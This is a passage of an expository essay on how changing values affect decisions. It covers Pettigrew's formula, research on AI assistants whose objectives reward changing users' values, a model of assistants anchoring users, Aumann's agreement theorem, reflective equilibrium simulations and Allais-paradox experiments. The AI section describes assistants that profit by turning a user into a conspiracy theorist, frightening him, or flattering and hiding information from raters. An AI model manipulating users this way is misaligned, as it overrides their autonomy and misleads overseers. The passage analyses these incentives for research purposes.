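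The formula works only if the scores of different selves are on the same scale, including its zero point. With a fixed set of selves, the zero point doesn't matter, because lowering all of one self's scores by 4 lowers every option's overall score by the same amount. But Aneri's police officer self exists only if she joins the police, so lowering that self's scores affects only the overall score for police work. With equal weights, police work beats conservation by 6.5 to 5. If we lower the officer's scores by 4, police work loses by 4.5 to 5, even though the officer's ranking of the options and the gaps between her scores haven't changed.

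Pettigrew considers several ways of putting different selves' values on a common scale. One assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to her best. He objects that a man who imagined worse and worse tortures would then count as valuing a lemon ice cream more and more, because it was further from the worst thing he could imagine. Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's place, but Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for very different future selves, and notes that Paul denies they can.

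Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. Aneri might judge that her liking for police work will grow by as much as she now prefers conservation to it. That would take her liking for police work from 3 to 5. Two such judgements about different outcomes are enough to fix the whole scale, and Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them. A police officer looking back might be able to, but Aneri has to decide before she becomes one, and it is hard to see how she could judge the size of the change without the kind of imagination Paul says she lacks.

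The formula can also recommend something that every self opposes. Suppose Aneri's scores were these instead:

| | Police work | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 5 |
| Later, if she joins the police | 10 | 11 |
| Later, if she goes into conservation | 1 | 2 |

All three selves prefer conservation. But with equal weights, police work scores (4 + 10)/2 = 7 and conservation scores (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, so Pettigrew's formula recommends police work. He rejected unanimity because people can agree for opposite reasons, as Maura and Noni did, but that reason doesn't apply here because nobody is uncertain. Police work wins because Aneri would rate both jobs higher as an officer. One can reply, with Bykvist, that the 11 she would give conservation as an officer concerns a life she never leads. Still, it would be strange for her to take advice that she rejects now and would reject later whichever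 job she took.

Being easy to please is also a problem when other people cause the change. Thaler and Sunstein accept a nudge if the people it affects approve of it by their own judgement. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that if a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change.

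A weighted average reduces this problem, since it also counts what she valued before the nudge. But it doesn't distinguish between ways of changing someone. Suppose that at twenty-nine our convert rated a life in the congregation at 2 and her career at 6, and that she would come to rate the congregation at 9. If both selves count equally, joining scores 5.5, and continuing with her career scores 6 if her values stay the same. If the congregation could raise the 9 to an 11, joining would score 6.5 and become the better option. The congregation could do this by answering her questions or by cutting her off from her friends, and the formula gives the same result either way. We could give less weight to values that other people have imposed on her, but then we would need to know which influences count as imposing.

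## Can a mathematical objective separate good influence from bad?

Pettigrew's formula doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from pressure. This matters more when a program serves millions of people, because it may score higher by changing what they want than by giving them what they already want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an assistant that can change the person it serves and compares eight objectives its designers might choose.

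### An assistant that can change its user

Engineers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of possible states of the world, a set of available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Because the reward function never changes, this framework suits a game with fixed rules better than a person whose values may shift.

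Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state is everything in a person's mind that affects how she rates the assistant's actions, and each state has its own reward function. An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world.

Cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change in cognitive state isn't always a change in values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants the assistant to serve it, but her values are the same as before. Carroll and colleagues think that hunger and new beliefs should generally not count as changes in the reward function, but they doubt that current methods of learning what people want can distinguish such effects from changes in preference.

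Each cognitive state's reward function rates every step, including steps the person takes in other cognitive states. A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when that state's reward function rates all the steps. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

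The main example is about Bob, who resembles the man who watched home repair videos. At each step the assistant either does nothing or shows him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
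| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show them, even if he recovers. No policy is best by both standards, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Treating Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world in an ordinary decision process doesn't tell a designer which objective to choose. Carroll and colleagues prove that any chosen objective can be expressed this way. Their construction records everything that happens and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is the score the objective assigns to the whole history. It works equally well for objectives that turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and for objectives that leave him alone.

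### Why influence pays

A natural first idea is to rate each step by the values Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Some recommender systems come close to using it, because they count clicks, and people click on what they want at the time. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals are:

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
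| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the higher total in each row. Influence therefore scores highest from the third step on, and its lead grows by 90 points with each step after that.

Someone who thinks each moment of a life should be judged by the values the person holds at that moment might accept this verdict, since Bob ends up with more of what he wants. Carroll and colleagues reply that the verdict depends on two disputed assumptions. One is that we can measure how well a life goes by adding up how well each moment goes, and the other is that Bob's two selves use the same scale.

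If Bob supplies the ratings himself, each of his selves also has a reason to exaggerate. Over ten steps, influence scores 800 and doing nothing scores 100. Bob in his natural state could reverse this ranking by rating the conspiracies at −1,000 instead of −100, which would lower influence's total to −100. The conspiracy theorist could then rate them at 200 instead of 100 and raise the total back to 800. Maximizing real-time reward can even rule out a policy that all of a person's possible selves consider best, much as Pettigrew's formula did with Aneri.

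### Influence compared with doing nothing

People's values change even without an assistant, so we need something to compare its effect with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, the path the person's values would have taken if the assistant had always done nothing. Since chance may affect this path, the baseline is a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

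This definition includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewarded a program only for being unpredictable. If the program's random behaviour happened to change users' values, the objective would create an incentive for influence, even though users' values were not part of it.

It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean, since a news site, for example, has to put some story at the top. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks stories by users' votes to show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline also isn't a standard of good values. If a neighbour would have drawn the home repair enthusiast into the conspiracy without the recommender, a recommender that kept him interested in shelves would count as influencing him.

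Carroll and colleagues use the baseline to state their Theorem 1, which covers real-time reward in a simple class of cases. These cases have finitely many states and actions, two cognitive states, and no chance events. The person leaves her first cognitive state only if the assistant takes a particular influencing action, which is available to it, and she can never return. Suppose the assistant can earn a higher long-run average reward per step by her new values after influencing her than it ever could by her old values without influencing her. Then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence if the assistant plans far enough ahead.

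The reason is that influence loses a limited number of points but gains some at every later step. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and she then gives one extra point per step, the total gain exceeds the loss after a little over 1,000 steps. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who recovers when the assistant stops, but the arithmetic is the same. Influencing him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. The arithmetic also applies to a tutor whose pupil comes to love algebra, because it doesn't depend on whether the influence is good.

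Designers might respond by making the assistant plan only a few steps ahead. This rules out some slow forms of influence and removes the incentive for others, but it also makes the assistant ignore later harm. For example, clickbait gets clicks right away but leaves readers disillusioned, so a program that looks only one step ahead will use it. Looking further ahead may prevent this, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored doing so partly for this reason.

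They also construct an artificial case to show that the better choice may keep changing as one looks further ahead. Influence earns 1 point at every step. Leaving the person alone earns almost nothing at the first step, then alternates between 2 points and 0. Influence is therefore better over any odd number of steps and worse over any even number.

### Eight objectives

The comparison needs three more examples. In a case from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but the assistant could motivate him to, and he would then find that he dislikes a poet's life. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an artificial personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge now, but would be glad of it once she had more energy. Finally, some readers of a news site prefer clickbait until they have had too much of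 it.

| Objective | Whose values rate the steps | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for all steps | Earlier objections count for nothing | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for all steps | It can lock people in or lead them into lives they come to hate | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he stays one; Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
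| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step under inaction | It cannot aim at better values than the baseline, and may still recommend influence | Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but her values must develop as they would under inaction | It rules out helpful influence too | Diana stays on the couch |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Later harm doesn't count | Readers get clickbait |
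| Privileged reward | One set that the designer has picked | Someone has to pick it, and serving it may lead the person away from it | If the designer picks Derek's ambition, he becomes an unhappy poet |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies | Diana stays on the couch |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. Companies train chatbots partly by asking people to compare answers they have just read, and Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward. If so, a chatbot can score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Under this objective, Derek's assistant oddly keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he gives his verdict and approves of all the poetry.

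Initial reward ignores any change in the person's values, but it can still give the assistant a reason to cause one. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and happens to recover, the assistant will turn him back into one. This is lock-in, which means keeping people at their present values when they might have changed them for good reason. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because as long as he is a conspiracy theorist he will ask to remain one.

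Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in a cooking game, where a robot works alongside a human player. At first she enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but each time she carries an onion she comes to enjoy carrying onions more. A robot that maximised her initial reward would stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would raise the team's score, because she might come to enjoy carrying onions. A robot that maximised real-time reward would instead keep her away from the plates until she gave in and carried onions, because each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked carrying onions.

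Serving someone's initial values can also mean changing them. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. By his initial values, drinking one unit is worth −1 and drinking two is worth 0. An assistant that serves those values will frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. He now drinks the amount he originally wanted, but he is so anxious that he rates his situation at −5.

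### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid having to say which influence is legitimate. It allows influence as long as the assistant's policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name), meaning that the policy does at least as well as always doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the assistant follows one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy does better under one of these reward functions and at least as well under all the others. The other seven objectives can all recommend policies that are not unambiguously desirable.

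Inaction always passes the ParetoUD test, and it is often the only option that does. Each time the assistant shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the total measured by his natural values falls 110 points relative to inaction, so showing him even one fails the test. That caution seems right in Bob's case. But ParetoUD gives a veto to every self the person could become, including selves that only manipulation would produce.

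The veto can also stop an AI system from talking a conspiracy theorist out of a false belief. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research which found that short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Suppose Bob would not stop being a conspiracy theorist on his own, and that while he is one, he would rate such a conversation below being left alone. ParetoUD would then rule out the conversation, however grateful he would be afterwards.

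Charlie's case shows a different weakness. ParetoUD allows the assistant to frighten him because, whichever target he has, he rates drinking two units above drinking one. Each of these comparisons holds his target and anxiety fixed and varies only the water, so none of them counts the harm of becoming more anxious. Once frightened, he rates his days at −5 instead of −1. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self, but Charlie might say he was harmed. They acknowledge that people in their model can rate only what happens while they have certain values, and cannot explicitly rate a move from one set of values to another. If Charlie could express the meta-preference that nobody should frighten him into drinking more, the result might be different.

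### The same numbers with another story

Diana's ratings are exactly the same as Bob's:

| | Do nothing | Nudge her to exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Diana when energised | −100 | 100 |

A nudge gives Diana energy, and without one she goes back to being tired. The two processes are therefore mathematically identical, and any objective that uses only the mathematical structure must treat Bob and Diana alike. It can't get Diana to exercise without also making Bob a conspiracy theorist. Yet many people would say that Diana judges exercise better when she is energetic, and that Bob judges conspiracy theories better in his natural state.

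If these people are right that the assistant should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, then no objective that uses only the structure gives the right answer in both cases. This argument covers every objective of this kind, not just the examples in the table. It also goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which was about an observer who has to guess people's values from their behaviour. Here the designer knows how Bob and Diana would rate every step in each cognitive state, and still cannot work out what to do from that alone.

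One could resist the argument by denying that the two cases differ morally. Tired Diana has asked the trainer to leave her alone, and someone who cares a great deal about autonomy will say that it should. Carroll and colleagues tentatively judge that leaving her alone is roughly acceptable and that nudging her is hard to assess, so they assume only for the sake of argument that the nudge is right.

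Another reply is that the description leaves out what makes the cases different. Exercise will improve Diana's health, and conspiracy theories will give Bob false beliefs. If we added health and true beliefs to the model, the two processes would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they think it would be very hard in practice to include everything that matters. Anyone who adds health and truth to the model and decides how much they count is also making a value judgement that doesn't come from the mathematics.

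Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would add several requirements. AI systems should keep the development of people's values coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection, and should leave people with more power to act. They also point out that institutions already shape preferences on purpose. Schools teach fairness, and public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes, so we do not usually leave alone preferences we think are harmful.

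Requiring values to be grounded in knowledge would distinguish Bob from Diana, since his new interests rest on falsehoods. It wouldn't help as much with our convert, because people disagree about whether her new beliefs are true. To protect people from manipulation, a designer first has to say which kinds of influence are manipulative, which is much of what we hoped to learn from the objective.

### What the eight failures prove

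Each failure in the table is a case where an objective provably recommends a particular policy. To conclude that the objective is wrong, we also have to judge that the policy is bad, which is easier in Bob's case than in Diana's. Although the examples are very simple, a single one is enough to refute a claim about all cases.

The eight failures are not an impossibility theorem like Arrhenius's, which shows that no ranking of populations can meet all five of his conditions. Carroll and colleagues examined eight of infinitely many possible objectives, so they conclude cautiously that a straightforward solution "may not exist".

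Some of the objectives fail by producing bad influence, and others are so restrictive that they prevent good influence. A designer could try something in between, such as real-time reward with a penalty for departing from the inaction baseline. The designer would have to choose the size of the penalty, and no size would separate Bob's case from Diana's, because the two are identical. But an assistant with this objective might still behave tolerably in most cases. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, since people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat someone whose values may change.

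### Does anchoring people to their past make them worse off?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a personal assistant that learns what its user has valued so far. It acts on those values and talks to her accordingly, which pulls her back towards them rather than towards a version of herself that is easier to please. The researchers simulated 1,000 users with such assistants, and proved a theorem about a single user and her assistant.

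The model represents values as points in a space. We can picture one dimension of this space as a line with three points on it: the user's values, the assistant's picture of her values, and the values that would serve her best in current social conditions, which the model calls "optimal". In the theorem, the optimal values drift steadily in one direction. At each step, the user's values move part of the way towards the optimal values, because she learns from experience, and part of the way towards the assistant's picture. The assistant's picture also moves part of the way towards her values.

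With the default settings, the optimal values move 0.002 per step. At each step, the user closes 5 per cent of the gap between herself and the optimal values, the assistant pulls her 10 per cent of the way towards its picture, and the picture closes 10 per cent of the gap between itself and her. In the long run, the optimal values, the user and the picture all move at the same speed. The picture must then trail her by 0.02, because 10 per cent of that gap is 0.002. The assistant therefore pulls her back by 0.002 per step. To keep pace, she must move 0.004 per step through learning, which requires her to trail the optimal values by 0.08. Without the assistant, she would trail them by only 0.04.

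If *v* is the speed of the drift, *w* the rate at which the user learns, *α* the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* the rate at which it updates its picture, the general formula is:

user's lag = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

If the assistant's pull rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the user's lag triples to 0.24. Its picture of her still trails her by 0.02, because that gap depends only on *v* and *λ*. She uses the assistant as long as its picture seems close to her actual values, so she has no reason to stop, although both have fallen further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

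Their Theorem 4.1 defines the loss of welfare as a weighted average of the squared distances of the user's values and the assistant's picture from the optimal values. The weights depend on how often she lets the assistant act for her. According to the theorem, this loss always increases with the strength of the pull, so the best strength is as close to zero as possible, and no fixed strength avoids the loss.

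The proof relies on the assumptions that the optimal values drift at a constant speed whatever people do, that users learn in the right direction when left to themselves, and that the assistant affects users' values only by pulling them back. It follows that a stronger pull leaves the user further behind. To conclude that she is worse off, we must also assume that welfare means being close to the "optimal" values, which is the assumption that favours updating.

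We can test this by changing only the measure of welfare. Suppose a user's values match the optimal ones at the start, and 1,000 steps later the optimal values are 2 units away. Her values are then about 1.92 units from where they began under the weaker pull, and about 1.76 under the stronger pull. The weaker pull is better if we measure welfare by closeness to the optimal values, and the stronger pull is better if we measure it by closeness to her starting values. As with Bob and Diana, the verdict depends on which values we use to judge the same outcomes.

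Tomašev and colleagues describe welfare in their model as happiness or as success in coordinating with other people, and disclaim any "prescriptive ethical claims". They list the model's failure to distinguish adaptive from harmful drift as a limitation. If a society is gradually abandoning its protections for human rights, an assistant that keeps people attached to their old values may do some good.

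The theorem is more convincing about some changes than others. An emigrant whose assistant keeps following the customs of the country she left may well be worse off, since much of what she needs in the new country is to understand and get on with the people there. But if our convert's assistant kept reminding her of the career she used to love, we couldn't say whether the reminders were harming her without first deciding whether obedience or her career was better for her.

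The optimal values in the model are a feature of the environment, and they need not be values that anyone holds now or will hold later. So the theorem also doesn't show what we lose by ignoring Pettigrew's advice to give future selves some weight, although Tomašev and colleagues suggest it does.

Tomašev and colleagues propose, as one remedy, weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from the optimal values. In simulations, this frees users after a sudden change in social conditions. But it requires information about how far the user is from the optimal values, and an assistant with that information would have little need to be cautious about influencing her. Tomašev and colleagues say that in practice the assistant would have to rely on indirect signals.

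Another remedy is to update the assistant's picture faster, which doesn't require knowing what is optimal. If the pull is 50 per cent but the picture is fully updated at every step, the user's lag falls from 0.24 to 0.06. Such an assistant would rarely lock anyone in, but it would also accept Bob's new values as soon as he became a conspiracy theorist.

In an extension of the model, institutions respond to what people value, so the optimal values change more slowly when users do. If institutions respond at the same rate as users learn, the optimal values move at half the speed they would otherwise have had, even without assistants. This fraction falls to a third with the default pull and a seventh with the 50 per cent pull. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", and label the speed of the optimal values the rate of "societal progress". That label fits a society moving towards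 equal rights for women, but the same slowdown would also delay a move towards the persecution of a minority, giving the victims more time.

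## Why do people who accept the same proofs still disagree?

Two people can check every line of a proof about value change, agree that it is valid, and still disagree about whether the person whose values changed is better off. Theorists have built models of perfectly rational people to see whether they would also disagree in this way. If they would, then ignorance, carelessness or stubbornness on one side can't be the whole explanation.

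### People who cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must assign the same probability to a claim if two conditions hold. First, they must have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. Second, their probabilities for the claim must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

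Here is a case adapted from one of Aumann's. The convert's sister and brother wonder whether she first visited the congregation on one of its prayer days, Monday and Thursday. At first they both think that Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are equally likely. The sister then finds out whether the visit was in the first or the second half of this period, and the brother finds out whether it was on Thursday. Each knows which question the other has had answered. Their probabilities that it was a prayer day depend on when the visit took place:

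| Day of the visit | Sister's probability | Brother's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Wednesday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Thursday | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the visit was on Monday. The sister knows it was on Monday or Tuesday, so she can work out that her brother's probability is 1/3. He can work out that hers is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 whichever day the visit was. They disagree, and each knows the other's opinion, but their opinions are not common knowledge. The brother cannot rule out Wednesday, and if the visit had been on Wednesday, his sister could not have ruled out Thursday, when his probability would be 1.

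Now he tells her that his probability is 1/3, which rules out Thursday. If the visit had been on Wednesday, she would now know this, and her probability would fall to 0. She replies that it is still 1/2, so he can rule out Wednesday too, and his probability rises to 1/2. They have reached agreement by exchanging only their opinions. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a paper that Econlib quotes, explain that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

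Aumann's short proof starts with the smallest set of cases that is commonly known to include the true one. The different things the sister might have learned divide this set into groups. If it is common knowledge that her probability is 1/2, then it is 1/2 in every group, so the claim has probability 1/2 in the set as a whole. The same reasoning applies to her brother's probability. Since they share a prior, the claim has only one probability in the whole set, and both siblings' probabilities must equal it.

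Aumann's theorem is about probabilities, and people can agree about those while wanting different things. Suppose the siblings know everything about the convert's life in the congregation and the life she would have had outside it, and so assign the same probability to every claim about what happened or would have happened. The sister could still rate the first life at 6 and the second at 2, and the brother could rate them the other way round, without contradicting the theorem.

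Someone who thinks there are moral facts might assign a probability to "obedience matters more than a career" and expect the theorem to apply. That would require the siblings to have a common prior about moral claims. The two observers who disagreed about whether the convert's feeling of peace was evidence that obedience matters more lacked a common prior of this kind.

Harsanyi held that rational people assign different probabilities only because they have different information. Aumann noted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect one another's opinions often still disagree. He did not think this was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias. He also remarked that reconciling opinions makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the priors differ innately. Two people with different priors about a coin can toss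 it a thousand times and will usually end up with similar opinions about it, but nobody has proposed an equally uncontroversial way to test whether obedience matters more than a career.

### Adjusting principles and judgements

Moral philosophers rarely start with probabilities. Many use reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and judgements until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that John Rawls, who named the method, thought we start with judgements at every level of generality, from verdicts on particular cases to abstract conditions on a moral theory. A person using the method might give up an attractive axiom because it implies that indoctrination is good for people, or accept an unwelcome theorem because she can't bring herself to reject any of its axioms.

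Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people who use this method well would end up with the same views. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. The model contains a fixed list of sentences and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. An agent has commitments, which are the sentences she currently accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. Three things determine how good her position is:

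- Account: how well her commitments match what her theory implies.
- Systematicity: how much her theory implies, given how few principles it has.
- Faithfulness: how many of the commitments she started with she has kept.

Her score is a weighted average of the three. She first picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends and never lowers her score. She is in full equilibrium if no other position scores higher and her commitments are exactly the sentences her theory implies.

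*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives the example of an agent who starts with three judgements. She accepts that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander must not shove a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five workmen, and that a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing somebody implies the first two judgements but contradicts the third. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness to her initial judgements, the agent adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Most people would sooner give up the principle, and an agent who gave more weight to faithfulness might too.

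Freivogel then ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations. The sentences were variables with no content. For each set, two agents started with different random commitments, which gave 26,000 runs. Both agents accepted the same valid arguments throughout and used the same method with the same weights, so they resemble people who accept the same proofs and differ only in their initial convictions.

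About half of the runs, 13,621, reached at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77 per cent reached only one. The others could reach several, because two adjustments sometimes scored equally well and the program chose between them at random. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs, or 27 per cent, both agents had the same one.

Agents can also end up with different but compatible views, so that someone could accept everything both of them believe without contradiction. Freivogel compared the starting positions with the equilibria and repeated the exercise with other weights:

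| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Same equilibrium, if each agent had only one | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

With every set of weights, more pairs were compatible at the end than at the start. Freivogel concludes that the method promotes agreement without guaranteeing it. But initial commitments that contradicted one another were automatically incompatible with everyone else's, so some pairs may have become compatible only because each agent had removed her own contradictions. With Freivogel's main weights, the average similarity between two positions, measured separately on a scale from 0 to 1, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

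Agreement was most common when systematicity had the greatest weight, since few theories imply a lot from few principles. Someone who doubts that morality is simple will not be persuaded by agreement reached this way. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give simplicity, and that weight is an assumption of the model.

Critics have also objected that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and started an agent from each of the 2,186 possible positions. In a typical set, 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria, so the method eliminated most combinations of views. However, in all 30 sets, each of the seven sentences was accepted in some equilibrium and denied in another, depending on where the agent started.

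In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found even less agreement with a different model. Their agents meet cases one at a time, often with an intuition about whether to accept them. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition conflicts with her principle, she can change the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or put the case off. Groups of ten agents who started with little in common ended with close to ten different equilibria. Agents could diverge even if they started with the same principle and intuitions, because they resolved conflicts differently and each decision limited the later ones. Having more intuitions made them diverge more, since it gave them more conflicts to resolve.

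Real people sometimes reverse a verdict on a case, but these agents never do, which may have kept them from agreeing. The agents in both models also don't talk to each other. Real people might converge more through discussion, though they might also copy whoever is most influential. The simulations do show that people who accept the same valid arguments can disagree without any mistake in logic, ambiguity or self-interest, because the agents in Freivogel's model had none of these and still usually ended up contradicting each other.

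### Hearing the case for an axiom

Psychologists and economists have studied whether real people come to accept an axiom when someone explains the argument for it. Most of this work concerns the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived the rule of maximising expected utility. Imagine drawing one of a hundred lottery tickets, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

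| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Option C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B but D over C. According to the sure-thing principle, you should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever option you choose. If we cover the last column, A is identical to C, and B to D, so anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because if winning nothing has utility 0, choosing A over B requires 11 times the utility of one million to exceed 10 times the utility of five million, and choosing D over C requires the opposite.

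The economist Maurice Allais defended the popular choices. Option A makes you a millionaire for certain, and he thought it reasonable to give something up for certainty, which neither C nor D offers. At a 1952 symposium in Paris, he put similar choices to Savage, who broke his own principle. Savage thought it over, changed his choice and concluded that he had made a mistake.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They asked 29 people to make choices of this kind, gave each of them an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but researchers later repeated the experiment with 147 people, who could win real money. Before reading an argument, 60 of them broke the principle,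 and afterwards 61 did, though many people had switched. Of the original 60, 32 came to respect the principle after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had respected it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's, 31 of them in the way he recommended.

These people may have understood something new, or they may have deferred to the experimenter. If they had only been deferring, we would expect them to follow both arguments equally often, but 53 per cent followed Savage's and 36 per cent Allais's. The violations also changed in kind, which suggests that people responded to reasons. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the pattern that Allais defended and its reverse, choosing B and C, which hardly anybody defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were of Allais's kind. Some deference may still have contributed to both percentages. But if the changes did reflect insight,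 some people gained insight into Savage's position and others into Allais's, and the two positions are incompatible.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. 83 per cent wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, but 75 per cent of these people broke it when they chose between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them revise either the choices or the rule. Of those in conflict, 34 per cent changed their choices to fit the rule, 16 per cent gave up the rule, and the remaining half left the conflict as it was.

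People in this experiment were told only that their own decisions clashed, so nobody had to argue with an authority. They were also less willing to adopt the control rules, which had no obvious appeal. Both facts make simple deference less likely, although some people may have revised their choices only to look consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that most violations are mistakes. That fits the people who corrected their choices, but it is less clear for those who knew about the conflict and left their choices unchanged.

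Even if everyone had adopted Savage's principle on reflection, that would not show the principle was correct, since a preacher can persuade his listeners of something false. The choices were also between small sums of money, so people had little reason to defend their first answer, while the convert's family and her congregation have far more at stake.

### How divided the specialists are

Professional philosophers have spent years on such arguments and still disagree, so more training might not have brought the people in these experiments to agreement. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020, when 1,785 responded. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports that in 2020, 62 per cent accepted or favoured moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them, and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. In 2009,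 the figures were 56 and 28 per cent. Among those who took a side, support for realism rose from 67 to 70 per cent between the two surveys.

Newcomb's problem, where you take either a closed box that may contain a million dollars or both boxes, is a better test of what mathematics can settle. Everyone who works on it can do the calculations, but they disagree about which calculation should guide the choice. In 2009, 21 per cent of the philosophers surveyed would have taken only the closed box and 31 per cent both boxes. In 2020, the figures were 31 and 39 per cent. A larger share took a side in 2020, but among those who took one, support for taking only the closed box rose only from 40 to 44 per cent.

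The 2020 survey went to a much wider group than the 2009 survey, which mostly covered leading departments, so small changes in the results may reflect who answered. Overall figures can also stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions. Still, the results give no sign that philosophers are quickly approaching agreement.

Philosophers largely agree about Nozick's experience machine, though nobody has proved a theorem against entering it. In a 2020 survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter and only 13 per cent said they would. When asked what well-being consists in, about half favoured an objective list theory and about a fifth a desire theory. Many of them therefore agree about the machine but disagree about which theory explains why.

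### Where the disagreement comes from

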